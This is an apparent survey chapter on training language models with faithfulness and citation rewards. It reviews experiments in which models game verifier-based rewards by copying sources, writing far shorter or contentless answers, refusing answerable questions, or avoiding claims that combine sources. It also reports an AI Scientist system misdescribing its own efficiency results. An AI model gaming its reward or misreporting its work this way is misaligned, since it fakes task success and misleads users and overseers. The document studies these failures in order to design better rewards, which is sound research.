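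## When copying earns the reward: experiments on faithfulness training

A model rewarded for supported sentences may copy more words from its sources, write less, or stop making claims that combine sources. These changes are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others. The table shows a sentence about the plant, followed by versions that each make only one of these changes. In this example, Report A contains the sentence "The plant employed 400 people in 2020" and Report B contains the matching sentence for 2024. A word counts as copied if it is part of a run of at least five words that also appears in a source.

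| Change | Text | Words | Copied | Synthesis claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Employment at the plant fell by a quarter between 2020 and 2024, from 400 people to 300. | 17 | 0% | Yes |
| More copying | The plant employed 400 people in 2020. The plant employed 300 people in 2024. Employment therefore fell by a quarter. | 20 | 70% | Yes |
| Less text | Employment fell by a quarter. | 5 | 0% | Yes |
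| No combining | In 2020, 400 people had jobs at the plant. In 2024, its workforce stood at 300 people. | 17 | 0% | No |

The last version contains only restatements, but measures of copying and length can't tell it from the first.

### Copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), human labelers were told to penalize inaccurate summaries but not copied ones. The model learned to copy because that was the easiest way to be accurate.

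The most detailed evidence comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained two Qwen3.5 and two Llama 3 models, with three to nine billion parameters, on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. Each question came with a few retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported, according to a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck verifier. The researchers prompted the models not to write citations, so the verifier tested each sentence against the retrieved passages instead of cited ones.

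Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are copied, and authored otherwise. Before training, the verifier rejected 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences on ASQA but only 4.2% of its copied ones. If *a* is the share of authored sentences that pass, *c* the share of copied sentences that pass, and *ρ* the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is:

*R* = *a* + *ρ*(*c* − *a*)

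With these rates, replacing one authored sentence in a four-sentence answer with a copied one raises the expected reward by almost three percentage points.

A better verifier would not remove the incentive to copy, because copied sentences are less likely to contain errors. In RAGTruth's human labels, which cover about 131,000 sentences, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

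The table shows the results on ASQA of training Qwen3.5-9B to raise this reward. A sentence is empty if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Correctness is measured as in ALCE's copying test.

| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
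| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 43.8% |

With plain GRPO, the answers got shorter within the first quarter of training, and the share of copied words passed 70% by the midpoint. At the end, 81% of the answers had no sentence the model had written itself.

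The same training led Llama-3.1-8B to a different shortcut. Its share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its correctness was 0.5%. A support reward therefore teaches the model to write whichever kind of sentence the verifier is least likely to reject, which isn't always a copied one.

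The common defences prevented one shortcut but led to another. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour, kept copying at its old level. The model could still gain reward by refusing or by writing emptier sentences. A copy penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the share of copied words, led the model to decline most questions. Across all four models, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

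DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher reward. Copying increased even when the two answers in each pair contained about the same amount of copied text. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu partly with negative rubrics, criteria that lower a report's score when it meets them, and these can penalize verbatim copying.

GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces copied sentences in good answers and discourages sound authored sentences in bad ones. Of the sentences from untrained models whose likelihood it would have changed, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported authored ones that weren't empty.

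### Paying only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' solution, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets 0 if it is copied, if the question alone supports it, or if the verifier's probability *p* that the passages support it is 0.5 or less. Otherwise its credit is 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5. A probability of 0.6 earns 0.26, 0.9 earns 0.85, and 1 earns 1.

The advantage has the same form as in GRPO, but it compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all sentences in the eight answers to the same question. If half of the sentences are copied and the other half are authored with a credit of 1, the copied ones get an advantage of −1 and the authored ones get +1, whichever answers they are in.

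Pham and colleagues tested the four trained models on five datasets. After training, the models copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often in all 20 combinations. At the median, the error rate of authored sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B, that number rose from 2.2 to 3.0.

The error rates come from a judge model and count only sentences that it rejects outright, but human annotators also found an improvement. They labeled 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences on ELI5 as unsupported before training and 24.8% afterwards. Two judge models rated answer quality about the same as before.

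One drawback was that the models answered most of the questions they had previously been right to refuse, and the judge usually preferred the earlier refusals. The copy test did not make authored sentences more reliable. When Pham and colleagues removed it from the credit for Qwen3.5-9B, the average error rate was 2.5%, compared with 2.9% with the test. With the test, the model did write more supported sentences of its own (3.0 per answer instead of 2.6).

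### Writing less

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, studied a stricter reward, which is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence in the answer and 0 otherwise. If each sentence has an independent 95% chance of passing, a 16-sentence answer earns the reward 44% of the time and an eight-sentence answer 66% of the time. A model can therefore easily raise its average reward by cutting sentences.

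In early runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers, which stopped the model from earning the reward with trivial ones. Even with this penalty, the finished models made fewer factual statements and left out more of what the question called for.

To counter this, they created a rubric for each question by having two language models list the points a good answer should cover and a third merge the lists. The coverage score *C* is 0.8 times the share of required points covered, plus up to 0.2 for optional points once the answer covers all the required ones. The combined reward is 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*P*, where *G* is the all-or-nothing support score and *P* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. An answer with one unsupported sentence loses half a point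 but keeps its credit for coverage.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, then for the DeepSeek model, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% / 21% | 0.46 / 0.36 | 16.0 / 19.4 |
| Support only | 41% / 51% | 0.33 / 0.16 | 11.7 / 8.6 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 31% / 50% | 0.42 / 0.22 | 19.9 / 8.9 |
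| Support, rubric coverage, preference | 27% / 38% | 0.50 / 0.46 | 24.9 / 17.8 |
| Rubric coverage only | 10% / 15% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 36.0 / 34.5 |

Only the combined reward that included rubric coverage and preference improved both support and coverage for both models without making answers less successful on the other tasks tested. It still gave up much of the gain in support. Rewarding the number of supported sentences made Qwen3-4B write more, but its coverage stayed below that of the untrained model, so the extra sentences often didn't cover what the question needed.

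Shorter answers can be better. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment reward to train a model to summarize single news articles. The average summary shrank from about 22 words to 18, and the share of its words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%. Yet raters found that 78% of the new summaries captured the important information, up from 62%. The old model had often added details that the article didn't contain, so cutting some of its words did the reader no harm.

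Rewarding a model for supported claims doesn't always shorten its answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and increased the number of supported facts. But the answers were preferred in only 43.5% of quality comparisons, probably because some of the added facts were less relevant.

### Avoiding claims that combine sources

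Authored-Sentence Credit penalizes verbatim overlap but gives no extra credit for combining sources. "Employment fell by a quarter" counts as authored, but so does "In 2024, its workforce stood at 300 people", which only paraphrases Report B. Both earn the same credit if the verifier assigns them equal confidence.

The verifier will probably score the paraphrase higher. Pham and colleagues sorted non-empty authored sentences by similarity to the closest sentence in the passages. The verifier accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third. Like FactCG, it also scores the chunks of a long passage separately, so it can miss the support for a synthesis claim whose two facts are in different chunks. Under this reward, a model that stops copying can still score highest by paraphrasing one source at a time.

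The copy test can reject even a sentence that combines two sources. In "The plant employed 400 people in 2020 and 300 in 2024", seven of the eleven words come from Report A in one run, so the sentence earns nothing. Adding "a fall of a quarter" lowers the share to seven of sixteen, and the sentence can now earn credit. Stating the conclusion helps here only because it adds words, and any five new words that the verifier accepts would have the same effect.

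Two results suggest that the gains didn't come mainly from synthesis. The number of supported authored sentences rose for all four models on ClapNQ, a test dataset that supplies only one passage per question. The typical similarity between an authored sentence and the closest passage sentence also stayed the same after training. It would probably have fallen if the models had started to combine sources much more often. This evidence is indirect, because Pham and colleagues didn't label synthesis claims.

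The rubric reward gives a model some reason to combine sources, because the rubric might require it to say how employment at the plant changed. But the judge is told to reject a factual sentence if "no clear excerpt" supports it, and a strict judge may find no such excerpt for the claim that employment fell by a quarter.

Suppose the rubric has five required points and no optional ones, and the answer is otherwise fully supported. Covering the missing point adds 0.4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.064 to the reward, while a rejection subtracts 0.5. If the preference score stays the same, including the synthesis claim raises the expected reward only if the judge rejects it less than about 13% of the time. Every judge that Leung and colleagues tested rejected good single-page citations more often than that. But if the answer already contains an unsupported sentence, a rejection doesn't lower the reward any further.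 The incentive to include the claim is therefore strongest in answers that have already failed the support check.

An older training method checked from the start whether a sentence's cited passages supported it jointly. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used ALCE's measures as rewards to train LLaMA-2-7B. The model gained 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages jointly supported and lost 0.2 for each one they didn't. It also gained 0.2 for each citation that passed ALCE's precision rule and each expected answer it included, and lost 0.2 for each citation that failed the rule and each expected answer it missed.

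Leaving aside the reward for expected answers, the claim of a fall by a quarter, if it cites Reports A and B, gains 0.6 when the verifier accepts it and loses 0.6 when it doesn't. A restatement with one citation gains or loses 0.4. If the verifier accepts restatements 95% of the time, a restatement earns 0.36 on average. The claim combining both reports must be accepted 80% of the time to match that. This reward can therefore favour synthesis over a single restatement, but only if the verifier reliably recognizes when sources jointly support a claim.

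The rewards also add up instead of averaging, so the model gains from every additional supported sentence. This may explain why answers didn't get shorter when Huang and colleagues trained on ASQA without the reward for expected answers. Those answers averaged 56 tokens, compared with 51 when they used all the rewards.

After the full training on all three ALCE datasets, citation recall on ELI5 rose from 49.7% to 60.9%, and precision rose from 45.7% to 60.2%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the answers had become "more extractive", though they didn't measure this. A check that reads the cited passages together lets a claim that combines them pass, but copying is still a safe way to pass, as ALCE's test with copied passages had shown.

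They also looked for citation errors in the answers to 30 questions. The published percentages imply that they found 19, two of which involved wrongly combined passages. In one case, a passage said that 34 former Purdue football players had received all-star recognition, and another said that four Purdue players were in the Pro Football Hall of Fame. The model wrote that "four of these players" were in the Hall of Fame, although neither passage said that the four were among the 34. These counts don't show whether training made the model combine passages less often, because nobody counted the correct combinations or the times the model could have combined passages but didn't.

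### The missing experiment

No published training run appears to have changed only the verifier, from a single-source check to a joint one, and then measured the effect on synthesis. Pham and colleagues and Wang and colleagues changed how the reward uses the verdicts, and Huang and colleagues used a joint check throughout. There is good evidence that support rewards can cause copying and shorter answers. Given the incentives, it is reasonable to predict that they also make models avoid synthesis, but these experiments don't test that.

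A direct test could train copies of one model on questions that each have a known synthesis claim and a tempting unsupported conclusion. For the plant, these would be the fall by a quarter and the claim that automation cost 100 people their jobs. Some questions should leave out Report B, so that a model which has merely learned to state changes would make mistakes. The copies would differ only in their citation check:

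| Version | When a claim earns the citation reward |
|---|---|
| No citation reward | Never |
| Single-source | At least one cited source supports the claim alone |
| Single-source, lower cutoff | The same, but with the cutoff set so that the check accepts as many claims overall as the joint check |
| Joint | The cited sources together support the claim |

All four versions would keep the same rubric reward, so training still rewards answering the question. The version with the lower cutoff matters because a joint check probably accepts more claims of every kind, and that leniency alone could change the model's behaviour.

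Annotators who don't know which version of the model produced an answer would count how many of its claims correctly combine several sources and how many of its conclusions are unsupported. The researchers would also measure each answer's length and number of copied words, to distinguish a drop in synthesis from a drop in length.

Existing automatic measures would help only partly. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) measures how many of the documents supporting a statement a system cites, using statements that at least two documents support. Its own system cited 64% of them, against 38% for an earlier method. But Reports B and C both support the figure of 300, so citing both for a restatement would raise the score. *Super Research* (2026) checks whether a report depends too heavily on one source, but a report that restated four sources in turn would pass. Annotators would therefore need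 to record which sources a claim needs together, as the WiCE dataset does with sentences.

If only the single-source version made fewer correct synthesis claims than the version with no citation reward, the single-source rule would be responsible. If the joint version also made fewer, the more likely causes would be the verifier's mistakes on synthesis claims or the fact that restating is generally safer. The joint check would be a poor choice if it also produced many more claims about automation causing job losses.

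The computing cost would be modest. One of Pham and colleagues' training runs with a nine-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, three runs of each version would take about 42 hours, plus the time for additional verifier calls. Paying people to label the synthesis claims would probably cost more than the computing.

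## Checking the path from sources to conclusion

A report can give both employment figures correctly, link each to the right page and still draw a bad conclusion from them. To catch this, a check has to test the steps between the sources and the conclusion. The most developed training method that does this is Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, which Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) present in *Chaining the Evidence*. They use it to train agents that search the web for short answers to complicated questions.

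### Following the evidence to a known answer

Developers often train search agents on synthetic multi-hop questions, which take several linked facts to answer properly. The usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, so a correct guess gets the same reward as a researched answer. One question leads from a hospital charity through a Canadian city to a scenic road, and asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained with this reward correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but it had looked up only the last few links. In its reasoning, it guessed that the city might be Ottawa or St. Paul, but the city was Kingston, Ontario.

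Zhang and colleagues turn the question itself into a checklist. Before training, a language model breaks it into single-hop rubrics, each stating one fact, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to find. E0 always stands for the answer. Take the question "A Danish company owns a factory that got an automated production line in 2022. How many people did the factory employ in 2024?" Its rubrics could be:

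- R1: E1 is a Danish company.
- R2: E1 owns the factory E2.
- R3: E2 got an automated production line in 2022.
- R4: E2 employed E0 people in 2024.

The agent's response then goes through three checks:

1. A judge model notes the name that the response gives for each placeholder. If a name is missing, every rubric that needs it fails. The names don't have to match the ones used to construct the question.
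2. The judge receives the text that the agent retrieved from all the pages cited in the response, up to 20, and decides whether this text fully supports each remaining rubric.
3. A program links each supported rubric to the entities in it and follows the links outward from E0. Only the rubrics it can reach count.

The rubric reward is the number of rubrics reached divided by the number of all rubrics.

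Suppose the agent answers 300 and names the right plant, but also names a Danish company that doesn't own it. R1, R3 and R4 are supported, but R2 is not. Starting from 300, the program reaches R4, then the plant, then R3. It can't reach R1, because only R2 links the plant to the company, so the reward is 2/4. Without the third check, the reward would be 3/4, and the agent could satisfy R1 with any Danish company.

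The second check pools all the cited pages, so a rubric can pass even if its support is spread over two pages. But this also means an agent isn't penalized for attaching a link to the wrong sentence. The third check tests only whether the facts share entities. Reports A, B and D are all about the same plant, so they would count as connected even if the production line had nothing to do with the job losses.

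### Why only correct answers earn the rubric reward

Let *O* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *Q* be the response's rubric reward divided by the highest in its group. The total reward is:

*R* = (1 − *α*)*O* + *αOQ*

Zhang and colleagues set *α* to 0.3, so a correct response that satisfies all four rubrics earns 1, and one that satisfies two earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent cites its sources.

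Wrong answers earn no rubric reward because GRPO compares responses within a group. If rubrics counted in a group of eight wrong answers to the same question, the response that satisfied the most rubrics would earn 0.3 and the others less, so training would make that wrong answer more likely. Under the formula above, all eight earn 0 and the group has no effect on training.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four search benchmarks for a model with four billion parameters.

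| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Full method | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Full method without the name check | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Full method without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
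| Full method, but wrong answers also earn rubric rewards | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

When wrong answers also earned rubric rewards, the model did slightly worse on every benchmark than with no rubrics. Removing the connection check lowered scores by 4.7 points on average, about twice as much as removing the name check. Zhang and colleagues explain that without the connection check, agents learned to find entities that fit single rubrics but had nothing to do with the answer. Raising *α* to 0.5 also lowered all four scores. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

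The reward also changed how much of the chain the agents documented. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all the larger agents (30 billion parameters) had solved, the average question had 10.1 rubrics. The agent satisfied 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on correct answers only, and 5.2 after training with the full method. Training on answers alone had taught the agent to skip steps. The rubric reward reversed this, but the responses still documented only about half of the chain.

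These counts depend on the judge model. A manual review of 164 of its citation verdicts found 95.1% correct. The verdicts came from only ten responses, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the errors were false rejections.

### Open questions have no answer key

The method is harder to use for research reports. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics depend on questions that include the conditions an answer must meet. "What happened to jobs at the plant, and why?" includes no such conditions, and there is no single known answer for determining which responses can earn the rubric reward. A developer could instead base the rubrics on each report's conclusions, but then the agent would choose what it is tested on, and its safest choice would be to avoid difficult conclusions.

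Training on short answers carried over to reports to some extent. On DeepResearch Bench, the larger agent's insight score rose from 28.85 before reinforcement learning to 31.66 after training on correct answers only and 35.87 after training with the full method. A reward for cited evidence doesn't have to make reports shallower. But these scores come from the benchmark's quality judge and don't show whether the citations were right. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train an agent with a single-source check, so their results don't show how much the joint check contributed.

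### Recording the reasoning

For open reports, *From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes that agents record how they reached each conclusion. It argues that nobody can audit a conclusion without such a record, even if every source is available. Its main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The system claimed to have improved training efficiency, but its experiment had raised accuracy while using 23% more computation and taking 18% longer. The logs contained the code that had run and its output, but not why the system had treated higher accuracy as efficiency, so the evaluators spent hours reconstructing its reasoning.

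The proposed record is a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. The agent labels each step as deduction, induction or synthesis, and each link shows a relation such as support or contradiction. In the plant example, a calculation would connect Reports A and B to "fell by a quarter". An inductive step would then connect that result and Report D to "automation probably caused the fall". A reviewer who doubts the conclusion could go straight to the inductive step.

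The paper's measure of soundness checks a claim against a single source and doesn't use these steps, so a claim that combines several sources scores 0 even when its record is complete and correct. Testing each step against its inputs would avoid this.

A recorded step may also differ from what led the model to its conclusion, since the model can write a plausible justification for something it would have said anyway. This is a serious problem for someone trying to learn why an agent went wrong, but it matters less to a reader of the report, who mainly needs to know whether the stated premises support the conclusion.

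In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing scores detect bad reasoning. For each of ten complex questions, they generated a normal report and an equally fluent one with deliberate flaws, such as circular arguments. The quality judge from DeepResearch Bench scored the flawed reports only about 9% lower on average, and rated several of them above the sound versions. DREAM's own reasoning score was about 40% lower for the flawed reports.

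To produce that score, an agent with search tools writes probing questions about the topic and a plan for checking the answers. A second agent extracts the report's reasoning, looks for outside evidence, and deducts points from 10 for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence. Human raters gave the plans 0.99 out of 1 for validity but the questions only 0.80 for verifiability.

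In another test, Ben Avraham and colleagues replaced true claims with false ones that their cited sources did state. FACT's citation accuracy score stayed the same no matter how many claims they replaced. A report can therefore get a perfect citation score even if all its claims are false.

An agent can also reason well but cite poorly. Of three open-source agents that Ben Avraham and colleagues compared, the one with the best reasoning score (69 out of 100) scored only 5 out of 100 for citations, mainly because it rarely cited anything.

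The experiment on flawed reasoning included no reports with reasonable conclusions that go beyond their sources, which is the most important case for inference claims. It therefore can't show whether a conclusion like "automation probably caused the fall" would be treated as an unsupported inference and lower the reasoning score.

### Should inference claims earn credit?

The argument for crediting claims that combine sources is that an entailment check rejects the explanations readers often want most, such as Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil. Developers reward this kind of content elsewhere. For example, one of the training rewards for Thomson, Thomson Reuters' model for legal, tax and journalistic work, gives the most credit to sentences whose removal would change the advice. In a legal report, these sentences are often inferences.

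The argument against giving credit is that a writer can present almost any unsupported conclusion as an inference. A writer needs no evidence to add "probably" to "the automated line cost 100 people their jobs". If a judge accepts the hedged version, a policy can learn to hedge made-up claims instead of dropping them, much as the models in the arithmetic experiment learned to include the word "python".

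The dispute therefore depends on whether a verifier can tell reasonable inferences from unreasonable ones while a model is being trained to pass its checks. None of the experiments described so far measures this. The case for crediting inferences is stronger in evaluation, where a benchmark can list them separately and let readers judge them. In training, crediting them gives the model an incentive to write more of them, so a verifier's false acceptances do more damage.

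### Different rules for different claims

Three systems avoid applying one test to every sentence, although none of them fully handles inference claims. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a system that runs computing experiments and writes papers about them. They set a separate evidence rule for each of four types of claim:

- A claim about earlier work needs a real publication whose content matches the description.
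- A number has to lead back to a recorded result.
- A description of a method has to match the code.
- A conclusion has to follow from other claims "through verifiable reasoning".

Their example of a conclusion, that a method outperforms a baseline by 5%, is a synthesis claim like "fell by a quarter". But the program that checks the draft has rules only for the other three types. Its test for numbers compares each number with a single line of the experiment log, so a calculated difference can pass only if the log contains it. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 passed.

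A separate critic model checks for exaggerated claims before drafting, but it misses some. Meng and colleagues found that papers rejected by an automated reviewer used phrases such as "near-optimal", while accepted papers made more careful claims from the same data.

The reward that Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* checks claims against each other as well as against sources. A judge first compares each claim with the documents cited in its paragraph. Each claim then earns points according to the verdict, and the report's score is the average:

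| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| Entailed | 1 |
| Partial | 0.5 |
| Uncited | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant | 0.05 |
| Contradicting | 0 |

Another judge checks whether claims rated "uncited" or "irrelevant" are implied by claims that have already passed, "either individually or jointly". Those that are implied count as entailed. Once the two employment figures have passed, "fell by a quarter" can therefore earn the full point without its own citation.

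Citing both reports could lower its score. The first judge reads the evidence in chunks, so it may see only one of the figures and rate the claim "partial". The claim then scores 0.5 and isn't reviewed again, because the second judge receives only uncited and irrelevant claims. An agent would do better to put the conclusion in a new paragraph without links. Sending partly supported claims to the second judge as well would fix this.

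"Automation probably caused the fall" doesn't follow from the other claims either. If it counts as uncited, adding it to a report that contains only the two employment figures lowers the score from 1 to (1 + 1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.7. The second check also relies on the first one's results, so if the first judge wrongly accepts "the automated line replaced 100 workers", the second can use that claim to approve the conclusion about automation.

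During training of the smaller Thomson model, the share of claims entailed by their citations rose from 47% to 65%, and the share of uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%. The share that passed only on the second check fell slightly. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model learned to support more claims directly. The model could also have drawn fewer conclusions from its own claims, and the published shares aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

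*Attributable by Construction* describes a system for summarizing several documents. A model breaks each document into atomic facts and copies the exact words that support each one, and a program finds those words in the document. The system then groups matching facts from different documents, but only if each entails the other. Comparing wording alone could match "30 killed" with "47 killed". Without the entailment test, the share of correctly matched pairs fell from 90% to 71%.

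In the plant example, Reports B and C both state that the plant employed 300 people, so their statements would form one group with two sources. Removing whole groups instead of single citations could fix ALCE's problem with redundant citations, because the check would then show that both the 2020 and 2024 figures are necessary for "fell by a quarter". However, grouping doesn't show that Report C merely repeats Report B, so a reader could still mistake them for independent evidence.

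Every sentence in the summary must name the groups it uses, so it can always be traced to specific passages. The paper stresses that those passages may still not support the sentence, so a verifier also tests the sentence and each fact in it against them. The verifier can accept "fell by a quarter" if it recognizes that the passages support the claim together. The conclusion about automation would not pass, and the system would delete it if repair failed. Deleting such a conclusion is sensible in a summary but not in a report meant to explain something.

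The paper also provides some evidence on whether agents need to record the path while they write. In one variant, the system wrote the same kind of summary first and searched for citations afterwards. Citation precision fell only slightly, from 84% to 79%, but 11% of the sentences had no citation, and the rest cited fewer passages. Searching afterwards usually found one good source but missed evidence spread over several. This weakens the claim that nobody can reconstruct a path later, but supports recording the path for claims that combine several sources.

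### The automation claim in parts

To make "automation probably caused the fall" easier to check, an agent could write out the argument behind it.

| Part | Statement | What a verifier can test |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The plant employed 400 people in 2020. | Whether Report A entails it |
| Premise | The plant employed 300 people in 2024. | Whether Report B entails it |
| Calculation | Employment fell by a quarter. | Whether the two figures entail it and count the same workforce |
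| Premise | The owner installed an automated line in 2022. | Whether Report D entails it |
| Assumption | The line did work that people used to do. | Whether any source supports it (none of the four reports does) |
| Inference | Automation is the most likely cause of the fall. | Whether it depends on unstated premises, and whether other causes fit the evidence |
| Confidence | "Probably" | Whether the report uses stronger wording elsewhere, and how often such claims turn out to be right |

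The first four rows need only entailment, so a joint check can handle them. An error there is also easy to locate. For example, if Report B counts only full-time staff, the calculation fails, and so does everything that depends on it.

A verifier can help most with the assumption, by reporting that no source supports it. To do this, the verifier has to avoid filling the gap from its own knowledge, which many models did in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. Writing out the argument also shows that the reports don't establish whether the jobs disappeared before or after the line arrived in 2022, because they give employment figures only for 2020 and 2024. If the plant already had only 300 workers in 2021, the new line can't have caused the fall.

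A verifier with search tools can look for evidence against the inference itself, such as employment figures for 2021 or signs of another cause. If it finds none, the conclusion becomes somewhat more credible, depending on how thorough the search was, but the sources still don't entail it.

The word "probably" is the hardest part to check. A verifier can notice if the report's summary drops the word and states the cause as a fact, but judging whether "probably" was the right level of confidence would take many such claims whose truth later became known. If an agent wrote "probably" 100 times and was right in only 40 cases, it was overconfident. But we may never know for certain what caused the job losses at a single plant.
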